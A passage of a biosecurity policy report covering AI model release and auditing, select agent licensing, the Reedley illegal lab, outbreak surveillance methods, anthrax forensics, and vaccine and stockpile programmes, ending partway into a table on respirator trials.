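In 2024 Google DeepMind tried to restrict access to AlphaFold 3, a tool that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Leading scientists objected in an open letter, and within six months the company released the code and the model's parameters, according to the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026). Other groups have released similar tools, including Protenix from the Chinese company ByteDance. A developer that restricts a tool therefore loses goodwill among scientists, and an attacker may use a competitor's tool instead.

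Supporters of open models have good arguments. Scientists can check an open model's results and adapt the model to a neglected disease, and outside experts can study its flaws. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to a company, and vaccine researchers don't lose access because a filter wrongly flags their work.

The main argument against publicly releasing a model's parameters is that release is irreversible, which is why Chan and colleagues call access control the most important layer of protection. Researchers have tried altering the parameters so that retraining is less effective at restoring dangerous abilities. This worked against ordinary retraining, but attackers who understood the method recovered some of the abilities.

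Much of the disagreement is about what a release adds to the models already available. Withholding a new open model protects nobody if ten others are at least as capable, but releasing the first one that can guide a novice through a dangerous project could add a lot of risk. Restrictions on the leading hosted models also work only until an open model catches up. If that takes nine months, governments have that long to prepare, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders.

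A sensible rule would depend on what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Chan and colleagues recommend testing models without their safeguards before release. The developer could first offer a model only on its own computers, then to vetted researchers, and publish the parameters if the tests found no serious biological danger. Most open models would probably pass, and developers could release them without much delay.

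Emergency powers are of little use once a model has been openly released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The company could switch off its own service but not the copies on other people's computers. American law also can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. The proposed CHINA FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal government devices, but attackers could still download them.

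### Regulators, licensed auditors or courts

The most direct approach is for a government agency to license powerful models and refuse licences to dangerous ones. The Belfer Center considers this better than having no rules but doubts that an agency could do it well. Legislation is slow, and AI companies pay far more than governments for the few people who understand both AI and biological risk.

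The Belfer Center prefers licensed private auditors, an idea it credits to the economist Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would choose a level of safety and license private firms to achieve it. These firms would test models and could impose requirements and fines on developers. Since every large developer would have to pay for audits, investors would have a reason to build good testing companies.

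Auditors might go easy on the companies that pay them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Belfer Center therefore proposes that developers fund the system but not choose or directly pay their own auditors. It would also restrict auditors from taking jobs at companies they had audited. The White House accord includes neither protection. Auditors would still lack classified knowledge unless the government gave some of their staff security clearances, so government testers would need to keep the biological weapons part of the review.

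Liability would let companies choose their own safeguards but make them pay for harm. Senator Chris Van Hollen has called for AI companies to be "accountable, liable and responsible for any harm they do", according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*. The Belfer Center discusses compulsory insurance, under which developers with better safeguards would pay lower premiums. For catastrophes, it suggests copying the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Industry would pay for damage up to a limit, and above that limit the government would guarantee protection for companies that followed the rules.

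Insurers have no past AI-enabled biological attacks from which to calculate premiums for developers' liability. Courts might also struggle to divide the blame between the model's developer, a company that modified it and a DNA supplier. As with DNA suppliers, liability therefore works better alongside regulation than in place of it.

The best arrangement for the largest developers is probably a legal duty to have their models tested. Licensed auditors would do most of the testing, and a government agency would have the power to delay a release. This would not suit the universities that make most biological design tools, because a full audit could cost more than the research project and a university group has little money to pay damages. Conditions on grants and controls on the most dangerous data would cover these groups at much lower cost.

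## Government programmes to license laboratories, detect outbreaks and identify attackers

An attacker who gets past the safeguards on AI models and DNA orders still needs somewhere to work, and releasing a biological agent would make people sick and leave physical evidence. The United States has run programmes to license laboratories, detect outbreaks and trace attackers for more than two decades, so these programmes have a track record that the newer AI safeguards lack.

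### Licences for listed pathogens

Anyone in the United States who wants to keep certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, called select agents, must first register with the government. These include the Ebola virus, the toxin ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules.

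To register, a laboratory must name the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records for anything that legally bars them from access, such as being in the country unlawfully, and repeats the check every three years. Inspectors visit before the program registers the laboratory. A registered laboratory needs approval to send or import an agent and must immediately report any theft, loss or release. The program can suspend or revoke a registration and refer serious breaches for fines or criminal investigation.

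At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered with the program and 8,902 people had access to select agents. The program carried out 196 inspections that year and barred 18 people. Laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. A "release" includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory, and none of the 273 made anyone ill. Since it began in 2003, the program has identified no illness among the general public caused by select agent work in a regulated laboratory.

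That is a good safety record, but it is weaker evidence of security. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria to other laboratories for years. Records checks also can't reveal what someone intends. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must assess whether their staff are suitable, but a trusted employee with a clean history who intended harm could still pass.

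Licensing also depends on which pathogens are on the government's list. In December 2024 the Department of Agriculture announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it was removing five pathogens, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria that were among the agents laboratories most often registered. A shorter list lets inspectors concentrate on the worst threats. But a pathogen designed from scratch with AI might not be on any list until officials learned it existed.

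### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian city of Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, Harper told the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. City officials then spent months asking the CDC for help. They say the agency refused to speak to them, and sometimes hung up, until their member of Congress, Jim Costa, intervened.

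CDC inspectors came in May 2023 and, working only from the labels, listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Many vials had no label or carried a code that nobody could fully decipher, but the CDC declined to test any of them, even after the city offered to pay. It reported no evidence of select agents. In July the city destroyed the material under a court order. Workers clearing the building said they had found a freezer labelled "Ebola", but nobody had photographed the label, and the containers inside did not carry the name.

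The House committee thought that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not fit a weapons programme. Nobody tested the vials, so the contents of those without pathogen labels are unknown.

After a two-week trial in May 2026, a jury convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to regulators, according to ABC30 Fresno's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). None of the convictions concerned the biological material. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that in late October the court moved his sentencing to 14 December and set a November date for his request for a new trial.

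On 31 January 2026 police searched a second site, a Las Vegas house that Zhu had offered as collateral for bail, and removed more than 1,000 samples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in any laboratory there. The FBI had not tested the material in Reedley, so its contents will stay unconfirmed, but it tested the Las Vegas samples and had results within weeks. It found mostly components for diagnostic kits, along with parts of influenza vaccines and some older influenza samples that sequencing showed were not engineered, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*.

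The Reedley case exposed several gaps. Inspectors visit laboratories that register, so one that never registers can escape notice. The House committee found no federal oversight of privately funded work on pathogens outside the select agent list. Zhu's companies had bought some of their pathogens from respected American laboratories, although he was a fugitive using a false name. When local officials found the Reedley laboratory, no federal agency took responsibility for finding out what it held. A CDC official told the city that the agency could not legally test vials unless the label named a select agent, a claim the committee believes was wrong.

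Costa responded with a House bill, the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025*, which would require distributors of highly pathogenic agents to keep logbooks. In February 2026 he and five colleagues asked for an immediate hearing (Office of Congressman Jim Costa, 2026), and in March two senators introduced a Senate version. The committee had contrasted the gap with the rules for cold medicines that contain an ingredient used to make methamphetamine, which require photo identification to buy.

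Logbooks would be cheap and would help investigators trace a purchase, but they would not catch someone who isolated a microbe from a patient or built a virus from synthetic DNA. Nor would they establish who should test an unlabelled vial. In January 2024, regulators proposed in the Federal Register a duty to report discoveries of select agents, but this would help only if someone had identified the agent. Border officers can seize suspicious biological material but similarly lack standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Giving one laboratory a legal duty to test such samples quickly, at federal expense, would fill both gaps.

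### Five ways to notice an outbreak

If an attacker works undetected, the next chance to limit the harm comes after the release.

| Method | What officials examine | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air samplers | Filters that collect particles from city air | A large airborne release of an agent on a short list | Covers few places and few agents |
| Hospital reporting | Symptoms, diagnoses and test results | Any disease that sends people to a doctor | Starts only once people are ill |
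| Wastewater testing | Sewage from a treatment plant or building | Pathogens that people shed, with or without symptoms | Doesn't show who is infected |
| Traveller sampling | Swabs from volunteers and waste from aircraft | Infections arriving from abroad | Tests a small share of travellers |
| Metagenomic sequencing | All the genetic material in any of these samples | Unknown pathogens as well as known ones | Costs more and may miss rare pathogens |

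Hospital reporting is the oldest way to detect outbreaks. Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases to health departments. Many emergency departments also send daily data on patients' symptoms, so that officials can spot an unusual cluster before anyone has a diagnosis.

Most of the other methods use a test such as PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but somebody has to choose what to look for. Metagenomic sequencing needs no such choice because it reads genetic material of every kind in the sample, but a new virus may be only a tiny part of that material. If one in every 100 million fragments in a sewage sample came from the virus, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would expect to see it ten times. If the virus were ten times rarer, the laboratory would expect to see it once and would have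 a 37% chance of missing it.

Chinese scientists used this method to identify the COVID-19 virus in a sample from a single patient, who entered hospital in Wuhan on 26 December 2019. They had the genome by 5 January, but it did not become public until 11 January, when a colleague abroad posted it without official permission, so better sequencing would not have shortened the six-day delay.

### BioWatch

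The United States launched BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks. Pumps in more than 30 metropolitan areas draw air through filters. Technicians usually collect the filters once a day, and a laboratory tests them for the DNA of a few agents. A result arrives roughly 12 to 36 hours after a release. That could still be early enough to help, because people who have inhaled anthrax spores usually take days to fall ill, and antibiotics work best before symptoms begin.

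BioWatch has cost around $80 million a year, and official reviewers have repeatedly doubted its value. In 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that it could detect an attack before doctors did only if the release was large, the agent was one the system tested for and the cloud passed a sampler. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security could not show what size of attack BioWatch would detect, because the department had never set testable performance requirements. GAO also reported 149 positive results from 2003 to 2014, none of them connected to an attack. Many of the agents BioWatch tests for, or their close relatives, live naturally in soil and animals.

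The department tried to replace BioWatch with machines that would test the air automatically, at an estimated lifetime cost of $5.8 billion, but cancelled the project in 2014. In 2021 the department's inspector general found that BioWatch operated in only 22 of the 50 states and did not test for every known threat.

BioWatch may also do little against a transmissible pathogen, since an attacker who wanted to start a pandemic would not need to release a large cloud over a city.

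### Sewage and airports

Wastewater testing has better evidence behind it because it is regularly used in natural outbreaks. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London sewage, and the government offered vaccine boosters to young children across the city before any case of paralysis appeared. In New York that summer, officials learned of the virus only when a young man became paralysed. They then found it in sewage that a COVID-19 programme had collected weeks before he fell ill but that nobody had tested for polio.

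Wastewater monitoring often detected COVID-19 only slightly earlier than other methods. *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (Peccia, Zulli and colleagues, 2020) followed an outbreak around New Haven, Connecticut. Virus levels in sewage ran six to eight days ahead of test results counted by the date officials reported them, but only zero to two days ahead of results counted by the date patients took the test. They ran one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. Most of the six-to-eight-day lead therefore came from slow reporting of test results, which faster paperwork could also have fixed.

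Sewage testing can also detect a virus that did not come from infected people. In 2024 scientists found H5 bird flu in the sewage of several Texas cities while the virus was spreading among dairy cows. Some of it may have come from discarded milk, so the finding did not show that people were infected.

The CDC has invited passengers at some international airports to give anonymous nasal swabs since September 2021. Laboratories test the swabs in pools, which saves money, and sequence any that are positive. In its first few months, at four airports, the programme found two new branches of the Omicron variant, one seven days and the other 43 days before anyone else reported them in the United States. The 43-day lead is less impressive than it sounds, because that branch never spread widely. In 2022 XpresSpa, the company that collected the swabs, valued its renewed contract at about $61 million.

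The CDC's wastewater system has cost about $125 million a year and covers well over 100 million people, which is roughly a dollar per person annually. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed cutting its funding to about $25 million. Private donors have also paid for wastewater monitoring and could replace some of the money. But if the network loses its sites between emergencies, it also loses the record of normal levels needed to recognise a sudden rise.

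### What an earlier warning is worth

Take a region of 10 million people where a new virus is spreading and infections double every four days. A programme swabs 500 randomly chosen travellers from the region each day, the test catches 80% of infected people, and results take four days. For simplicity, assume that everyone infected so far still tests positive. If f is the share of the region infected so far, the number of positive swabs the programme should have collected by then is

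M = (500 × 0.8 × f) ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/4)) ≈ 2,500 × f

The division adds in the smaller numbers from previous days. If M is the expected number of positives collected so far, the chance of collecting at least one is 1 − e^(−M), which reaches 95% when M is about 3. At that point f, the infected share of the population, is 0.12%, or 12,000 people. By the time the result arrives, infections have doubled to 24,000.

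Swabbing twice as many travellers would halve that number, which is equivalent to detecting the outbreak four days earlier. Getting results in one day instead of four would allow detection three days earlier without extra swabs, and might well cost less.

With infections doubling every four days, a warning one week earlier would leave officials facing about 7,000 infections instead of 24,000, a reduction by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If infections doubled every three days, the factor would be about five. The earlier warning helps only if someone acts on it, and a week of argument about whether one odd result is genuine would cancel the benefit.

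The airport programme also has to detect an outbreak before doctors do. Suppose that 1% of infected people go to hospital, ten days after infection, and that doctors recognise a new disease after 20 admissions. Those 20 admissions imply 2,000 infections ten days earlier, which would have grown to about 11,000 by the time doctors recognised the disease. In this case hospitals notice before the airport programme does. If severe illness instead took 30 days to appear, infections would have reached about 360,000 by the twentieth admission. Sampling people who feel well is therefore most valuable against a pathogen that spreads for weeks before it makes people seriously ill.

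### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The spores infected 22 people, 11 through the lungs and 11 through the skin, and five died. A doctor in Florida recognised the first case from the patient's spinal fluid.

The FBI soon identified the spores as the Ames strain, which laboratories in several countries used. Scientists then noticed that a few colonies grown from spores in the letters looked unusual, and traced the differences to mutations. They developed tests for four of the mutations and applied them to more than 1,000 Ames samples from about 20 laboratories. Eight samples had all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask at the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

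Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, was responsible for the flask. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department announced that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and no jury heard the evidence.

A National Academies committee reviewed the science in 2011 and concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The spores in the letters had not come straight from the flask, since someone must have grown them again at least once. The committee also thought the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and that the FBI had not explored this possibility enough. In 2014 GAO added that the FBI had no good measure of how much confidence to place in its genetic matches.

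Even a perfect match to the flask would not have identified the sender, because more than 100 people had access to it. The case against Ivins rested on other evidence, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

The investigation also harmed another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest", and the government eventually settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

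### What genetic evidence can establish

Microbial forensics, the use of biological evidence to trace a pathogen to its source, works best for ruling sources out. If a suspect's sample differs from the attack material at many places in the genome, the two probably have no recent common source. A close match is weaker evidence, because many laboratories may hold almost identical stocks. Its weight depends on how many of those stocks investigators have tested.

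Engineering may leave extra clues, such as leftover pieces of standard laboratory DNA or a laboratory's habitual choice of parts. In a public competition in 2020, programs tried to match engineered DNA to the laboratory that had made it, out of more than 1,300. The best program ranked the correct laboratory first about four times in five. Such programs can produce leads, but every correct answer in the competition was a laboratory that had openly shared its DNA, and a secret weapons programme would not be among the choices. The absence of clues also does not prove that a pathogen is natural, because some methods of engineering leave no obvious trace.

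A virus's genome can leave the origin of an outbreak unsettled, as it has with COVID-19. American intelligence agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, and nearly all judged that nobody had genetically engineered it. They still disagree about whether it first infected people through an animal or a laboratory accident, and a genetic sequence can't show who was present at an accident.

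AI could help investigators identify an attacker or help the attacker avoid identification. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks for tools that distinguish natural sequences from ones an AI model generated or improved, for reference databases, and for watermarks that would show which design tool produced a sequence. Reference databases may be a better investment than watermarks, because users of an open model could remove the watermark and investigators need something to compare a sample with, whoever designed it.

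### What needs a state

Private groups can sequence pathogens and test wastewater, but they can't make hospitals report cases or laboratories hand over samples. The FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks shows why the power to demand samples matters. Laboratories chose which samples to send, and one of the scientists who prepared them was Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI later named as the attacker.

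In an earlier case, a search warrant helped investigators trace an outbreak to its source. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious commune sickened more than 700 people in Oregon by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars. Health officials first blamed food handlers. About a year later, the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers, and police then searched its laboratory and found a matching strain.

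Governments can also combine genetic evidence with intercepted messages, financial records and the reports on suspicious DNA orders that go to the FBI under NSTM-6. If they prosecute, they must show a court some of their reasoning. If they accuse a foreign state, there may be no trial, and other countries will have to decide whether to trust secret evidence. Publishing the genetic data and letting foreign laboratories repeat the tests would make an accusation more convincing.

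### Privacy

Wastewater testing seems unusually private when thousands of people contribute to each sample, and becomes less so as the area sampled shrinks. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the COVID-19 virus in one dormitory's sewage, tested all 311 people who lived or worked there and found two who were infected without symptoms. That may have prevented an outbreak, but the same method could single out a household or reveal drug use in a small building. Metagenomic sequencing also reads human DNA, which raises a further privacy concern.

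Rules can remove much of the privacy risk from wastewater monitoring. A programme can sample only large treatment plants except in an emergency, delete human sequences before storing the data, and publish only totals. The law could also stop police from using the data to investigate ordinary crimes. The right rule after a suspected attack is less clear, because investigators would then have a good reason to search the data. Requiring a judge's approval for each search would allow this without giving every police department permanent access to people's health data.

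Such limits also have a practical purpose, because a health programme that people regard as part of law enforcement would probably detect less. Traveller sampling depends on volunteers, and patients who fear the police may avoid doctors.

Investigations also need limits on what officials disclose about suspects. Hatfill lost his reputation through official statements and leaks, though he was never convicted. Officials could keep suspects' names confidential until they bring charges, which would hinder investigators very little.

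### Learning from very few attacks

No biological attack is known to have killed anyone in the United States since the anthrax letters of 2001. Those 25 years are only weak evidence that the government programmes that followed the letters prevented fatal attacks. Even if the chance of a fatal attack had been 11% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none.

The quiet period is also weak evidence that prevention works. Suppose the new programmes cut the annual risk of an attack from 4% to 2%. The chance of 25 years without an attack would then be 60%, compared with 36% if they had no effect. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the programmes halved the risk or did nothing should now be only about 63% confident that they worked.

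BioWatch's lack of a genuine detection is just as ambiguous, since there may have been no attack to detect. Officials can learn more by testing the programmes. They can release harmless particles near air samplers, add a harmless genetic marker to sewage without telling the laboratory, and ask forensic teams to trace samples whose origin a referee already knows. Such tests would measure how often each programme fails, and Congress could consider the results before renewing its budget.

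## The record of vaccines, protective equipment and emergency powers

An early warning saves lives only if doctors can treat patients and everyone else can avoid infection. Companies rarely prepare for an attack that may never come. Governments have therefore spent more than 20 years trying to make up for this with money, legal protection and compulsion, and COVID-19 tested all three at once.

### Six tools and the problems they address

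| Tool | Why the market falls short | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Companies can't charge everyone who benefits from new knowledge | Taxpayers bear the cost of failures |
| Guaranteed purchase | There are no customers before an attack, and governments may force prices down after one | Officials may choose the wrong product or company |
| Stockpiles | Nobody earns a return on supplies held for a rare emergency | Products expire |
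| Emergency authorisation | Slow approval harms people who have no say in how fast it happens | Officials decide on weaker evidence |
| Protection from lawsuits | A maker could face ruinous claims over a product that mostly benefits others | Makers have less reason to take care |
| Compulsory production orders | A factory may earn more from its existing customers | An order can't create a factory that doesn't exist |

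Grants work best for early research. Promising products often stall later, when a company has to pay for large trials and a factory. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity writer Richard Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

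In a declared emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. This can go wrong, as it did in March 2020, when the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients on thin evidence. It withdrew the authorisation in June.

The case for protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits dates from 1976, when insurers refused to cover a swine flu vaccine and its manufacturers would not supply it until Congress made the government liable instead. The PREP Act of 2005 now shields the makers of emergency countermeasures from nearly all lawsuits except those for wilful misconduct. Injured people apply instead to a federal fund, which by 2025 had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products and paid only a few dozen. A more generous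 fund would treat injured people more fairly without exposing manufacturers to lawsuits.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a factory's other orders and pay for new production lines. It also lets competing companies plan together with some protection from antitrust law. The Belfer Center complains that officials tend to use these powers only after a crisis has exposed a shortage.

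### BioShield's first contract

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 and gave it $5.6 billion, hoping that a guaranteed customer would draw drug companies into biodefence. According to GAO, the first contract was an $877.5 million deal with VaxGen, a small Californian company, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government would pay only on delivery.

VaxGen never delivered any anthrax vaccine. Its vaccine was unstable, and the US government cancelled the contract in December 2006. Miller estimated in *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract* that the cancellation would delay a stockpile for 25 million Americans by at least three years.

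GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) blames both government officials and VaxGen. Officials awarded a purchase contract while the vaccine was still in early development, then demanded 25 million doses within two years, which would have been unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. VaxGen accepted although it lacked expertise and had few other sources of money. No one knew at the outset what evidence the FDA would require before allowing emergency use.

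Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* points out that large drug companies mostly stayed away from BioShield. Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a 30% chance of success. A promise of $877.5 million is worth about $263 million on average, less than the development cost, so a company with better uses for its money would decline. A small company might accept, since it can lose no more than its investors have put in. A purchase promise alone can therefore attract the companies least able to deliver the vaccine.

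In December 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for late-stage development, and let BioShield pay companies as they reached milestones. The record since then is better. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the budget request of the federal preparedness agency that runs both programmes, counts 109 FDA approvals and clearances for products BARDA supported. BioShield has supported 39 products since 2007, though the agency gives two figures, 27 and 34, for the number that have reached the national stockpile or suppliers' own stores. These totals don't show how well the products would work in an attack, or which of them companies would have developed anyway. But two of the vaccines and six of the treatments have already been used in recent responses, including those to outbreaks of mpox and Ebola.

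### Operation Warp Speed

DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov't Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) describes Operation Warp Speed as a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), the physician Junaid Nabi puts its cost at $18 billion. The government announced the programme on 15 May 2020 and wanted the first doses by January 2021.

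Officials ordered six vaccines before knowing whether any of them worked.

| Developer | First large US order, 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses | None |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion for 100 million | July 2022 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion for 100 million | 11 December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion for 100 million | None |
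| Johnson & Johnson | About $1 billion for 100 million | February 2021 |
| Moderna | About $1.5 billion for 100 million | 18 December 2020 |

If each vaccine had an independent 40% chance of success, buying one would fail 60% of the time, while buying six would produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). The real chances were not independent, because the six vaccines used only three technologies, but spreading the orders was still a sensible way to insure against failure.

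Companies normally finish their trials before they pay for mass production. Operation Warp Speed had them do both at once, and the government accepted that it might have to throw doses away. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 8 participants who received the vaccine and 162 who received a placebo developed COVID-19, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The FDA authorised the vaccine 11 months after the virus's genome became public.

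Pfizer took no American development money and had only a promise of payment for authorised doses, much like VaxGen's. This type of contract worked for Pfizer because it had cash, factories, a partner with a promising technology and a worldwide market. Vaccine designers also knew which protein to target from years of publicly funded research on related coronaviruses. A vaccine against a rare weapon would have few of these advantages.

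Manufacturing the vaccines went more slowly than inventing them. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they were due to deliver by the end of March. The Belfer Center blames improvised contracts for some of the delay. It also warns that Warp Speed relied on military staff and logistics, which might be needed elsewhere in a war.

The centre proposes a reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military in return for guaranteed peacetime business. Biotechnology companies would similarly promise perhaps a tenth of their laboratory or factory capacity. The United States has activated the air fleet three times since 1951.

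In 2020 the US government paid to reserve space at Emergent BioSolutions' factory in Baltimore. Workers there contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, spoiling up to 15 million doses. Unlike an airliner in daily use, a vaccine line that sits idle until an emergency is untested. A reserve of vaccine factories would therefore have to pay for regular production runs and inspections, as well as for companies' promises to provide capacity in an emergency.

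### The missing masks

The Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and most were never replaced. In early 2020 it had about 12 million in date and 5 million expired. HHS estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, so the usable stock was about 0.3% of the potential need.

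Part of the reason was competition for the stockpile's money. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine from Emergent had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. In 2007 GAO warned that more than $100 million worth of anthrax vaccine a year could expire unless the stockpile shared its supply with the armed forces, which use a lot of it. The health and defence departments agreed to do so in 2008.

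Expiry is still a problem. ASPR values the stockpile at $11.9 billion. If products lasted ten years on average, replacing them would cost about $1.2 billion a year, more than the $938 million available for replacement, storage and all other expenses. Testing old products and extending their expiry dates helps, but ASPR (2026) acknowledges that the budget has not kept pace with requirements, and as many as 13 more products are due to join the stockpile by 2029.

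In 2025 the stockpile closed two warehouses for protective equipment and one for ultra-cold products, freeing almost $38 million for other uses that year. Federal officials want states to build their own stockpiles. State stockpiles are quicker to reach, but fifty of them need more supplies in total than one national stockpile that can send everything to the first state attacked. The national stockpile has less of an advantage in a pandemic, when every state needs masks at the same time.

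### The cuts of 2025 and the budget for 2027

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless part of a virus. In May 2025 HHS revoked Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop one against bird flu, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced that it was ending 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, though it allowed some final-stage contracts to finish.

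Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to fund vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. The COVID-19 vaccines did lose much of their protection against infection as the virus changed, but they kept more of their protection against severe illness. AJMC (2025) reports that the vaccine scientist Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong" and warned that it could leave the country vulnerable in a pandemic.

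Whole-virus vaccines, the chosen alternative, are also slower to produce because manufacturers must grow the virus itself. The cancellations may do more lasting harm to companies' trust in the government. A company that has seen the government abandon one set of contracts will want more money, or more of it in advance, before accepting another.

Congress gave ASPR $3.69 billion for fiscal year 2026, more than the $2.83 billion the president had requested. The president has again proposed large cuts for 2027, according to ASPR's figures.

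| Programme | 2026, $ million | Proposed for 2027, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA advanced development | 944 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 938 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 |
| Hospital readiness | 307 | 30 |
| Reserve of drug ingredients and related work | 2 | 327 |

Specialists at federal health agencies estimated in July 2026 that preparedness needed $53.5 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. They wanted $13.7 billion for BARDA in 2027, about ten times the president's request for BARDA's development work and BioShield combined. Agencies have an interest in large estimates, and Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the plan didn't set the clear priorities it would need if Congress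 funded only part of it.

### When no vaccine fits the pathogen

The government buys countermeasures for 17 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified. Nabi argues that an attacker could use AI to alter an agent so that existing vaccines or drugs no longer work against it. Any stockpile has this weakness, but stockpiles are still useful because known agents remain the easiest for most attackers to use. Nabi also cites a 2025 National Academies report that found that current tools cannot design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch.

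One alternative is a platform, a method of making vaccines that needs only a new genetic sequence for each target. The factory, most of the ingredients and much of the safety data stay the same. Some treatments act on the patient's body instead of the pathogen. ASPR is funding a trial of three such drugs for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure that many infections can cause.

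The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Meeting CEPI's target would require prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, factories that keep running between emergencies, and trial designs agreed in advance. Even for influenza, the disease the United States has prepared for most, the federal target is 660 million doses within six months of manufacturers receiving the vaccine strain.

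A hundred days is also a long time in an epidemic. In the earlier example, a region of 10 million people detects an outbreak at 24,000 infections. If infections kept doubling every four days, the virus would reach almost everyone in about five weeks. If masks, cleaner air and fewer contacts lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, about 770,000 people would have caught it by day 100, and the vaccine could still protect the rest.

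Doctors also need to find out quickly whether old drugs work, and no company has much reason to pay for a trial of a cheap one. Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial tested the steroid dexamethasone in thousands of COVID-19 patients and found within months that it cut deaths among those on ventilators from 41% to 29%. The Belfer Center contrasts this with the United States, which launched hundreds of small trials that often duplicated each other and enrolled too few people to show whether a treatment worked. The center proposes standing contracts that would let major hospitals join large trials immediately.

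### Respirators and cleaner air

Physical barriers work against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. An N95 respirator catches at least 95% of test particles of the hardest size to filter. Air leaking around the edges is often the bigger problem, so American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 reduces what the wearer inhales to a tenth. Elastomeric respirators, which have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, protect at least as well and last for years.

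Trials in daily life have found smaller effects.

| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
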